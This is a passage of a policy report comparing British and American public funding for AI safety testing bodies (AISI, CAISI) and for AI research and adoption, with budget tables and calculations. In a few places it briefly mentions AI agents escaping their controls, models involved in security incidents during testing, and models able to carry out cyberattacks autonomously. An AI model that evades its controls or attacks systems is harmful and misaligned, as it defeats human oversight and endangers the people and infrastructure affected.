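| 2027-28 only | £120 million | £180 million | +161% |

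In all four rows, AISI's total for the four years is £360 million, an average of £90 million a year, as long as it receives all the money by March 2030 and none of it replaces the earlier £240 million. That average is 50% more than DSIT had planned, and it is the safest annual figure to use until the government publishes the yearly amounts. If the period runs beyond 2030, the average will be lower.

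None of this changes what AISI can spend in 2026-27 unless some of the money arrives before April 2027. The Supplementary Estimates for that year, due early in 2027, should show whether it does.

### The rest of the October package

The Treasury released its plans on 24 October. Hürriyet Daily News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing in the preceding few months. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives the fullest list of sums.

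| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AISI | 120 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in important computer systems | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield, to defend such systems with AI agents | 60 |
| Sovereign AI Fund, to invest in British AI companies | 60 |
| Contracts for AI research and procurement | 60 |
| AI projects run with regional mayors | 30 |
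| Research on AI and the economy | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to problems in public policy | 15 |
| **Total** | **621** |

About two thirds of this £621 million is for protection of some kind (£415 million), and AISI gets 19% of the total. The £206 million that isn't for protection is mostly for British industry and research.

The Budget of 28 October confirmed the earlier amounts for AISI, biosecurity, both cyber projects and the Sovereign AI Fund, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, also announced two items missing from the Treasury's preview. A National Agentic Security Unit will get £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, and public services such as hospitals and schools will get £24 million for cybersecurity.

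With those two, the list comes to £685 million, while Koopman gives a total of more than £700 million. The difference could include the £10 million a year that the Treasury promised for work on AI and jobs, which has no stated total, and the expansion of the National Cyber Security Centre in Manchester, for which the government gave no figure.

#### Safety money that does not go through AISI

Several of these items could reduce the risk of a catastrophe even though none of the money would appear in AISI's budget. The largest is the biosecurity initiative, with £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing medicines against the most worrying pathogens. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by working on earlier detection of biological threats and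 faster development of vaccines and treatments.

The lab's approach to risk differs from AISI's. AISI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so that the developer can fix the model or hold it back. That does little good if the developer ignores the result or if anybody can download the dangerous model. A vaccine would still work in both cases. It would also work against a natural outbreak, so some of the £165 million is probably better described as public health spending that the government would have good reason to pay for anyway.

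The National Agentic Security Unit is much smaller but closer to the other half of the Bletchley warning, that people could lose control of a model. In March 2026 Narayan named no mechanism for coordinating preparations for such an event. Seven months later the government was funding the unit to respond to AI agents that escape their controls. The funding is £40 million over an unstated number of years, so it is unclear how large the unit will be.

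The £130 million for the two cyber projects is harder to classify. The Bletchley signatories were particularly worried about cybersecurity, and an attack that disabled the electricity grid for weeks could be catastrophic. But most attacks are far less serious, and most of the benefit will come from preventing ordinary theft and disruption. Stan reports that the plans followed a week in which software flaws forced government websites across Europe offline. The Cyber Shield's £60 million also includes £25 million of industrial support, through a challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity companies.

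The package includes £205 million for biosecurity and the agentic unit, which bears on catastrophic risk but does not go through AISI. Including all the cybersecurity money raises that figure to £359 million. AISI's £120 million is therefore between 25% and 37% of the safety money in the package, depending on how broadly safety money is defined. A comparison that uses only AISI's budget leaves out the rest, and this omission matters more for Britain after October 2026 than before.

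The package also attracted company contributions that are easy to mistake for public money. The Cabinet Office introduced the lab as "backed by up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". The government is providing £100 million of that, while OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £100 million each, mainly as credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their listed price if it has spare computing capacity, and the lab cannot use them to pay biologists.

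### What AISI buys with its money

DSIT's plans give AISI a single line, with no division between staff, computing and grants, but the number of staff gives some indication of the split. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said AISI had "over a hundred" technical experts. Dividing £60 million by 100 gives £600,000 each, far more than the civil service pays any researcher. If a technical expert costs AISI £200,000 a year including pension and office space, which is an assumption and probably a high one, a hundred of them cost £20 million. The other £40 million would have to cover everything else, such as additional staff, computing, contractors and grants.

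In the same speech, Narayan compared AISI's role with that of the factory inspectorate Britain created in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan called the inspectorate "a modest beginning, and insufficient to the scale of the challenge", but thought it had established the important principle that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. Unlike the inspectors, who could enforce the law, AISI has no powers over the companies whose models it tests.

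Testing requires a lot of computing because evaluators have to run a model through the same task many times and often let it work for hours. AISI's priority access to public computing facilities keeps part of the cost of this computing off its own budget.

AISI spends some of its money on grants. Its Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. This is enough to fund 25 projects at the maximum amount. Researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, and DSIT said AISI would prioritise work that would not happen without its support.

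#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the AISI-led consortium that Narayan cited in Parliament, is a larger grant programme. It gives researchers money, access to computing and mentoring from AISI. It began in the summer of 2025 with about £15 million and had over £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then it had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Splitting the whole fund among those projects would give an average of £450,000 each, but the government was planning a second round for the summer, so the first grants were probably smaller.

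Much of the growth came from outside money. OpenAI put in £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million increase, and Microsoft and others added more. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropic funds, a Canadian research institute and Australia's AI safety institute. Two British public bodies are also backers: ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research.

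This makes the £27 million hard to place in a comparison of public budgets. Adding it to AISI's £60 million would count AISI's own contribution twice and treat gifts from companies as British government spending. Leaving it out would miss whatever ARIA and UKRI are paying, because their money is on other lines of DSIT's table. The UK government published OpenAI's share but no breakdown of the rest.

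The funding also creates a possible conflict of interest, because AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support a programme it leads. The grant fund is separate from the testing, and £5.6 million is a small amount to both sides. Still, the *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* argued in 2025 that evaluations of AI systems must be insulated from partnerships with industry. This separation would be harder to maintain if the budget grew only through company contributions.

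#### More jobs on the same budget

AISI has taken on new work since DSIT set its flat budget. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest models and, with the National Cyber Security Centre, examining how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government also wants AISI to help shape international technical standards for AI, which Narayan linked to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AISI already coordinates an international network of bodies that develop ways to measure and evaluate advanced AI.

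Even with the October money, AISI's testing and research might therefore grow by a smaller proportion than its budget. If the budget rises from £60 million to £90 million and half of the increase goes on standards and emergency planning, testing and research will grow by at most a quarter.

### A new name and a new department

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In the letter to the committee chair ten days later, he said the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of DSIT were handling, but it would get a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

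Ministers presented the new name as a clarification. The written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025) says the name matched the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". It also cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. So loss of control remained part of AISI's job.

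The AI Now Institute welcomed the signs that AISI might investigate the risks of using AI in national security, but warned that "under the banner of security" it could check systems superficially and declare them safe before they were ready. AISI's move into work on crime matters more for the budget. Some of its £60 million now goes to work on fraud and child abuse, which are grave harms but not what the Bletchley signatories meant by a catastrophe. No published figure shows how much.

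Burnham's government moved AISI out of DSIT in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Ruth Anderson, a minister in the House of Lords, told peers AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but separated it from the Sovereign AI Unit and the bodies that fund most British research, which went to a new business and science department.

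Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", and asked for an assurance that AISI could keep up its momentum. Anderson pointed out that the AI minister now attended cabinet. She also confirmed that UKRI's £9.22 billion budget would continue, but Computer Weekly reported no similar promise about AISI's £60 million.

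## How much does the United States spend on its AI testing centre?

CAISI had about $15 million for the financial year that ended in September 2026, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI much more. About two thirds came from the yearly spending law and the rest from a loan meant only for 2025 and 2026. President Trump has asked for $27 million for 2027. Congress had not agreed to this by early December 2026, so CAISI was running on roughly $11 million a year.

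Several other sums circulate as "CAISI's budget", and most are accurate figures for something else.

| Sum | What it refers to | Can CAISI spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The most Congress allowed for CAISI in 2026 | Yes |
| $11 million | NIST's starting point for CAISI's 2027 budget | Yes, as a yearly rate |
| $15 million | CAISI's 2026 money, including half of the loan | In 2026 only |
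| $20 million a year | A House committee's bill for 2027 to 2032 | No, it is an authorisation |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | Not unless Congress provides it |
| $28 million | The same request, in NIST's June 2026 slides | Not unless Congress provides it |
| $55 million | The least Congress wanted NIST to spend on all its AI work in 2026 | Only the part meant for CAISI |
| $73 million | The president's request for all of NIST's AI work in 2027 | Only the part meant for CAISI |
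| $100 million a year | An amendment to the House committee's bill | No, its sponsor withdrew it |

### Three years at about $10 million

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST. The announcement came too late for the president's 2024 budget request, which had gone to Congress that March. In the 2024 spending law, Congress let NIST use up to $10 million to set up the institute.

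For 2025, President Biden asked for about $48 million more for AI work at NIST, much of it for the institute. Congress funded the government that year with a full-year continuing resolution instead of a normal spending bill, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The increase therefore did not happen. For 2026, Congress again set a limit of $10 million.

Congress's funding for the institute has stayed about the same since it was founded, under one president from each party, while inflation has reduced what the money can buy.

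### A new name and a new purpose

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The new centre was to evaluate and improve American commercial AI while keeping it secure. It would also be the industry's main government contact for testing, and would resist foreign regulation of American technology that Lutnick considered unnecessary.

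NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the formal case for the president's request, likewise justifies a larger CAISI partly as a way to secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The argument is coherent, because a test that can catch dangers can also help sales. Hospitals, banks and foreign governments may be more willing to buy an AI system that a respected laboratory has measured.

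Much of the testing for weapons and cyberattacks remained after the change, and IFP describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments. But the case for the 2027 increase does not mention loss of control, the other half of the Bletchley warning. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, CAISI is to help with research on controlling AI, alongside DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. IFP thinks $26 million a year, close to the sum the president requested, would leave CAISI too small to work with DARPA.

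The Action Plan also doesn't require anyone to fund this work. IFP points out that the plan lists things agencies "should" do, so it recommends CAISI's tasks but doesn't legally require them.

### What CAISI had in 2026

The president signed the 2026 spending law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the financial year it covered, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The House had passed it 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

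The explanatory statement that accompanied the law provided "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress told agencies to follow the statement and to get the committees' approval before moving money between programmes, so NIST could not simply ignore this limit.

The rest of the 2026 money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their computer systems. It lent $10 million for 2025 and 2026 together. IFP assigns half of that to each year, which brings its total for 2026 to $15 million.

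The true split may have been slightly different. NIST recorded a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. NIST doesn't connect this transfer with CAISI, but it was probably the first part of the loan. If so, $5.7 million remained for 2026 and CAISI had up to $15.7 million that year.

The loan also had a narrower purpose than CAISI's ordinary budget. It was for work such as building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, and developing good practice so that federal agencies could adopt AI securely. IFP includes the loan because this work overlaps with CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan. That seems reasonable for measuring how much testing CAISI could do in 2026. Including it in a baseline for later years is less reasonable, because the loan covered only two years and any part that NIST has to repay will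 come out of a future budget.

In 2025 NIST had $51.0 million for all its AI work but committed only $38.2 million of it. It had 81 AI posts but only enough staff to fill 67 of them for a full year. For 2026 it expected to commit $70.0 million by adding leftover money to that year's new funding. NIST does not give these figures separately for CAISI, but they suggest that slow hiring, as well as a small budget, has limited how much AI work NIST can do.

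### Why $55 million is the wrong figure

The explanatory statement gives CAISI $10 million for 2026, but people often give its budget as $55 million. The same statement directs NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on all its AI research and measurement science. The CAISI figure comes right after that one, so readers may miss it, or they may assume that CAISI does all of NIST's AI work.

Mistaking the $55 million for CAISI's budget makes CAISI look at least five times as large as Congress intended. Congress wanted NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI and at most $10 million of new money on CAISI, so NIST could have followed both instructions while giving CAISI nothing that year.

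In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories, including the software company Workday, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee (ARI, 2026). They described the $55 million as funding for NIST's AI research, "with $10 million allocated to" CAISI, and asked Congress to increase both sums.

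The remaining $45 million or so has some relevance to safety. It pays for guidelines, benchmarks and standards, and NIST's AI work includes a risk management framework that many organisations use voluntarily. An estimate of what the US government spends on making AI reliable should include some of this money. But the work covers AI of every kind, from medical software to factory robots, and much of it has little to do with catastrophic harm from frontier models.

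### Is the 2027 request $27 million or $28 million?

Both figures describe the same request, and the difference is an adjustment for inflation. NIST had $56.0 million for AI in 2026. Before asking for any expansion, it raised this by $0.947 million for higher pay and prices, which gave a base of $56.947 million for 2027. The president then asked for $73.0 million. The increase can be measured from either starting point:

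73.0 − 56.947 = 16.053

73.0 − 56.0 = 17.0

The budget submission's total for CAISI is $27 million, which is the smaller increase plus an existing base of $11 million. In their June slides, Gates and Szakal added the larger increase to the same base and got $28.0 million. If the base already includes the adjustment for inflation, they counted that adjustment twice.

The $27 million figure probably includes the full adjustment of $0.947 million. Adding that to the $10 million Congress allowed for 2026 and the increase of $16.053 million gives exactly $27.0 million. This would also explain why NIST gives CAISI a base of $11 million when Congress had set a limit of $10 million. NIST does not explain how it divided the adjustment among its AI programmes, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, $27 million is the better figure to quote, because it is in the formal submission to Congress and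 IFP also uses it.

The proposed increase from $11 million to $27 million would multiply CAISI's budget by almost two and a half, and it is the only programme increase in the NIST request. The request would cut quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, and end federal support for a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. CAISI is therefore a high priority within this administration's NIST budget, though its increase is less than 2% of what NIST as a whole would lose.

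IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models that were much better than earlier ones at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Within days, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that protects the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. The $27 million therefore reflects what the administration thought CAISI needed before those events.

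### What the increase would buy

NIST would spend about $11 million of the new money on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This second use gives some idea of how far CAISI's remit has moved from its original one, since a model's political slant is not the kind of danger the Bletchley signatories had in mind.

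The request includes 34 new posts, such as five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers or scientists, and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Salaries for the specialist posts are about $144,000 or $169,000, far below what leading AI companies pay for similar skills. IFP thinks CAISI would have to use special pay rules to attract senior researchers.

NIST assumes that vacancies will reduce this staff time by a quarter in 2027, leaving the equivalent of 25 people working all year. Their salaries and benefits come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the increase. Most of the other $11.0 million would go to research contracts, other outside services, equipment and running costs.

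NIST does not give CAISI's present headcount either. NIST's 93 AI posts in 2026 cover the same broad set of activities as the $56.0 million. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, the $11 million budget would pay for at most 31 people, with nothing left for contractors or computing. By comparison, AISI has more than a hundred technical staff.

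NIST also forecasts how many reports on frontier models CAISI would publish:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For 2027, this works out to $4 million per extra report. This is a crude measure because some of CAISI's most useful work may never be published, such as a warning to a developer about a flaw or a classified briefing. The lower row is more informative. At its present size, CAISI expects to publish only four evaluations a year, while American and Chinese companies together release many more frontier models than that.

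### What Congress has done about 2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House version of the 2027 spending bill, in May by 32 votes to 28. The bill would give NIST's main research account $1.0 billion, including $274.6 million for local projects chosen by members of Congress. Its paragraphs on NIST do not specify an amount for CAISI.

The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, excluding the local projects, according to Gates and Szakal. This is $3.8 million less than the president requested and 14% less than in 2026. NIST could still expand CAISI under the bill, but it would have to cut its other laboratory work even more deeply.

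The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, as one of five spending bills. Its overall summary supports AI research at NIST and other science agencies, along with quantum science and weather research, but gives no amount for AI research. The committee was more generous to science in general. The Stand Up for Science Foundation found that most of the committee's figures for civilian research are close to the 2026 level, which would mean that an increase for CAISI put less strain on the rest of NIST's budget.

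The funding figure for an office as small as CAISI usually appears in the documents that accompany a spending bill, as it did for 2026. The decisive document is the joint statement that the House and Senate issue with the final law, which they cannot write until they agree on the law.

No such agreement was near in early December. The stopgap was due to expire on 11 December, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported at the end of November that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House had reportedly suggested extending funding to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said nobody was talking about finishing the full-year bills.

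The two chambers then disagreed about the form of the stopgap. On 7 December the Senate was preparing a package that would combine government funding into early 2027 with the annual defence bill and a farm bill, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). House Republican leaders wanted a separate funding bill and published one the next day (CBS News, *House unveils short-term funding bill to avoid shutdown*, 2026).

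Under either approach, CAISI would continue at about the 2026 level for several more months, and for half of the 2027 financial year if the stopgap lasts until the end of March. It would also be without the loan. Unless NIST has found a replacement, CAISI's annual funding has fallen from about $15 million to $10 million or $11 million, a drop of a quarter to a third.

A late increase would still be useful. Under the House bill, NIST's research money would "remain available until expended", so CAISI could spend in 2028 whatever arrived too late for 2027. But it would lose months of hiring, and a specialist with an offer from an AI company may accept it before Congress approves the money.

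#### Money from elsewhere

CAISI could grow a little without a new spending law. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of the main research account, and suggests moving some of that money from other AI work to CAISI. The Department of Commerce also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff without charge. Borrowed staff would not appear in CAISI's budget, so the budget can somewhat understate the centre's capacity.

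IFP also wants Congress to pass the EPIC Act, which would create a charitable foundation to support NIST with private money. The foundation could pay for fellowships and industry partnerships that are hard to run on government funds. But it could also create a conflict of interest, because AI companies would be among the obvious donors and CAISI tests their models. The same potential conflict exists in Britain, where OpenAI helps fund the Alignment Project.

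### The bills to authorise CAISI

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reported. That yearly amount is about twice what Congress provided for 2026, but $7 million less than the president requested for 2027.

Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient" for the number of tasks the bill would give CAISI. He proposed an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI would need. He hoped to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the full House. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, but did not want an argument about money to hold up the bill.

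The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it too, because the right number was unclear. The limit could matter as much as the funding, since CAISI cannot use extra money for testing without people who know how to do it.

The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security", the word Britain chose for its own institute in 2025.

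The main practical benefit of such a law would be to make CAISI harder for a commerce secretary to change or close. In 2025 a commerce secretary renamed it and changed its mission without a vote in Congress, and a later one could do so again or close it. The law would also give appropriators a funding target, though they could still fund CAISI above or below it.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much broader bill, *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, which covers CAISI in its first title, on the governance of frontier AI. Roll Call reports that the bill would give CAISI a legal basis, set safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws is far more contentious than CAISI, whose own bill had no opponents in committee, so combining the two could delay the CAISI provisions.

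## How much do Britain and the United States spend on building and adopting AI?

Britain plans to spend between £525 million and £840 million a year on building and adopting AI until 2030. The range is wide because the two largest programmes overlap by an amount the government has not published. The US government had about $4.2 billion for AI research in 2025, the latest year for which the total reflects what Congress provided. In July 2026 the White House pledged more than $5 billion for AI in science, but agencies are to find this money in their own budgets, so most of it can't simply be added to the research total.

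All of these sums are plans or permissions to spend. Even the American figures labelled "actual" are the amounts Congress made available, which can differ from what agencies paid out.

### The £2 billion for Britain's Action Plan

In January 2025 the British government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for growing a domestic AI industry and using AI more widely. The Spending Review that June gave DSIT £2 billion to carry it out in full. Civil Service World lists the main parts:

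| Part of the £2 billion | £ million | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to 500 | Capability |
| AISI | 240 | Neither |
| TechExpert, which funds PhD students | 48 | Mostly capability |
| Research computing and everything else | At least 1,212 | Mostly capability |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three, because the list has no separate figure for computing. Most of it is probably the extra £1 billion that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced in June 2025 for a twentyfold increase in the computing power of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers. This money counts as capability spending, although a biologist may use the same machines to run an existing model, which is closer to adoption.

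The Sovereign AI Unit works with the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender and investor, to support "national AI champions". If the unit buys stakes in companies that succeed, the government could recover its money or make a profit, so the final cost could be well below £500 million. AISI's spending on tests and salaries earns no such return. HM Treasury did not specify the period over which the £60 million it added to the Sovereign AI Fund in October 2026 would be spent.

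Excluding AISI's share, the Action Plan has £1.76 billion. That is £440 million a year if the plan runs for the same four years as AISI's money, or £587 million a year if it runs for the three years that day-to-day budgets cover. Four years is the better assumption because computers and company stakes are capital spending rather than day-to-day spending. Some of the full £2 billion, including AISI's part, continued earlier funding.

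### How much of UKRI's £1.6 billion is the same money?

In February 2026 UKRI published its first AI strategy, with £1.6 billion for the four years to 2030, or £400 million a year. AI is UKRI's largest single area of investment, but it makes up only 4% of the £38.6 billion that UKRI will have over those years, according to DSIT. The £1.6 billion is part of UKRI's settlement, so the strategy mostly set out how UKRI would divide money it was already due to receive.

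Adding this to the Action Plan would count some money twice. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* explains that the £1.6 billion includes work UKRI will do on DSIT's behalf, and that this part could change. UKRI also describes its strategy as a key part of delivering the Action Plan. It names three projects within the total, all of which the government had announced before:

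- up to £250 million for cloud computing for the AI Research Resource, announced in July 2025
- up to £137 million for using AI in science, announced in November 2025
- £36 million to upgrade Cambridge's DAWN supercomputer, announced in January 2026

The cloud computing is for the same resource that the Action Plan promised to expand. Anyone adding up the press releases could therefore count that £250 million three times, in the Action Plan, the July announcement and the UKRI strategy.

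The true total lies between two extremes. If the programmes do not overlap at all, they come to £3.36 billion, or £840 million a year. At the other extreme, UKRI might deliver everything in the Action Plan except AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The total would then be UKRI's £1.6 billion and the unit's £500 million:

(1,600 + 500) ÷ 4 = £525 million a year

If only the three named projects overlap, the figure is £734 million. The lowest estimate is based on the unit getting its full £500 million, and would fall if it got less.

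The £1.6 billion is also hard to split between capability and adoption. UKRI has six priorities, including new AI technology, the use of AI in research, skills, and data and infrastructure, but gives no amount for any of them. Of the named projects, the two for computing (£286 million) are capability spending and the £137 million for AI in science is adoption. That leaves almost three quarters of the money unsorted. Beyond the £1.6 billion, UKRI says it will spend a significant amount on AI from the rest of its budget.

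From 2026-27 onwards, these programmes will be harder to follow in the accounts, because the July 2026 reorganisation split them between departments.

### Using AI in British public services

AI Frontiers, which trials AI in public services, counts as adoption spending, and its £40.5 million was new money. It does not belong in the range above because it covers only 2025-26, the year before the Action Plan money starts.

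The 2025 Spending Review provided a much larger sum, £1.9 billion over three years, for cross-departmental digital projects, but the share that will go to AI is unknown. About £1.2 billion of the total was an increase on existing plans. Some of the money will pay for AI tools meant to shorten hospital waiting times, speed up planning decisions and make civil servants more productive. It will also pay for a government app, a digital wallet for official documents and the replacement of old computer systems, none of which needs AI.

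The £1.9 billion averages £633 million a year, more than the low estimate for the Action Plan and UKRI combined. If a quarter of it went on AI, British adoption spending would rise by about £160 million a year. No published breakdown shows what share goes on AI, so this money appears in the final table but not in the British total. The total also leaves out whatever hospitals, police forces and the armed forces pay for AI from their own budgets.

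Spending on adoption may pay for itself, while spending on safety research usually does not. At the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, Koopman reports. A finance minister who believes even the lower figure has a strong reason to fund adoption, even without a view on catastrophic risk.

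### The American research total

The most complete American figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. The report has one total for research mainly about AI and another for AI work within programmes with a different main purpose, such as robotics or medical data. The two totals can be added without double counting because agencies report each project's main purpose only once.

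| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mainly about AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI work within other programmes | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **Total** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

The 2025 total is about 2% of all federal research and development funding, which the Congressional Research Service put at $192.2 billion. American technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, mostly in data centres and chips.

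The largest share of the federal money goes to medicine. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had $1.26 billion for AI research, 30% of the total. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most kinds of university science, had $890 million. The defence department had $855 million, including its research agency DARPA, and the energy department had $646 million, including its nuclear weapons agency.

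These shares allow a rough split between building AI and using it. Health and farming agencies mostly want AI as a tool, so their $1.6 billion is best counted as adoption spending. The other $2.6 billion is mostly capability spending, although some of it pays for weather forecasting, transport and other uses. The split is rough because NIH researchers sometimes invent new AI methods and NSF pays many scientists to apply existing ones.

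NIH's figure is also less exact than it looks. Most of its AI money is in the second row of the table, where the AI share of each NIH programme hardly changes from year to year. For research on managing large datasets, the share is 40.3% in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request. NIH probably applies fixed percentages instead of counting projects. Almost a quarter of the federal AI total in 2025 depends on these percentages, which may be out of date if biologists now use much more AI than when NIH chose them.

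Official figures for NSF's AI funding depend heavily on the method of counting. For 2024, NSF put its own AI funding at $636 million, while the council's two rows for NSF total $825 million. For the 2026 request, NSF's figure is $655 million and the council's is $517 million. The president therefore asked for a small increase on 2024 by NSF's count, but a cut of more than a third by the council's.

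NSF's own figures also suggest a shift towards adoption. Between 2024 and the 2026 request, AI funding falls by 17% in its computer science division. AI funding rises from $20 million to $50 million in the biology division and from about $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences.

#### What the total leaves out

The council's definition of AI research excludes some of the inputs to AI that count as capability spending. DARPA had $731 million for electronics research in 2025, and the 2026 request would raise this to $1.0 billion. None of this money is in the AI total, although better chips are one of the main reasons AI has improved. Federal agencies also had $1.9 billion for advanced computing facilities and applications in 2025, but counted only $230 million of it as AI work.

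Much of this research would go ahead without AI, because missiles, telephones and weather forecasts also need chips and computers. Including all of it would overstate the American figure as badly as excluding it all understates it. The $4.2 billion, which also excludes military purchases of finished AI systems, is best read as a cautious count of research.

### Did American AI research fall by a third in 2026?

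The president's request for 2026 was 33% below the 2025 total. The council attributes most of the cuts in computing research to efforts to save money and to agencies usually getting more than the original request for high-priority subjects.

Congress gave agencies more than the request proposed. NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026, 3% less than in 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request would have cut NSF's AI research by 42%, so NSF's AI funding probably fell much less than the request implied, and the same may be true of other agencies. The council used the request's figures in its report, although it published the report in May 2026, four months after the 2026 spending law.

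Money from Congress does not always reach researchers. Kovac reports that in July 2026 members of Congress questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large differences between planned and actual funding for 2026. Kratsios did not know the details. The 2026 total for AI could therefore be between the requested $2.8 billion and roughly the 2025 level.

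For 2027 the president has requested $655.2 million for AI at NSF, the same amount NSF gives for the 2026 request. The House Science Committee notes that this is below the 2025 level. AI would still avoid most of the proposed cuts to NSF, whose total budget would fall by 55%, to $4.0 billion.

### The $5 billion for AI in science

The Genesis Mission is an American programme to speed up research with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 without a defined budget. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the total but does not break it down by year or agency.

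AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports some of the parts:

| Agency | Promised amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defence department | Over $200 million | 2026 |
| Defence department | Over $1.3 billion | 2027 |
| Energy department | Over $250 million | Not stated |
| NASA | Over $100 million | The next few years |

These come to $1.85 billion, a little over a third of the pledge. Participants in a partnership between the government and outside organisations promised a further $800 million. This does not count as public money, and some of it is not cash. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of credits for its AI models and cloud computing.

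#### New money or a new label?

Most of the $5 billion appears to be relabelled existing funding. Kratsios told Congress that it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and said in the same hearing that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. If NSF pays for an AI project with money it would otherwise have given to a chemist, the government is prioritizing AI over chemistry, but total research spending stays the same.

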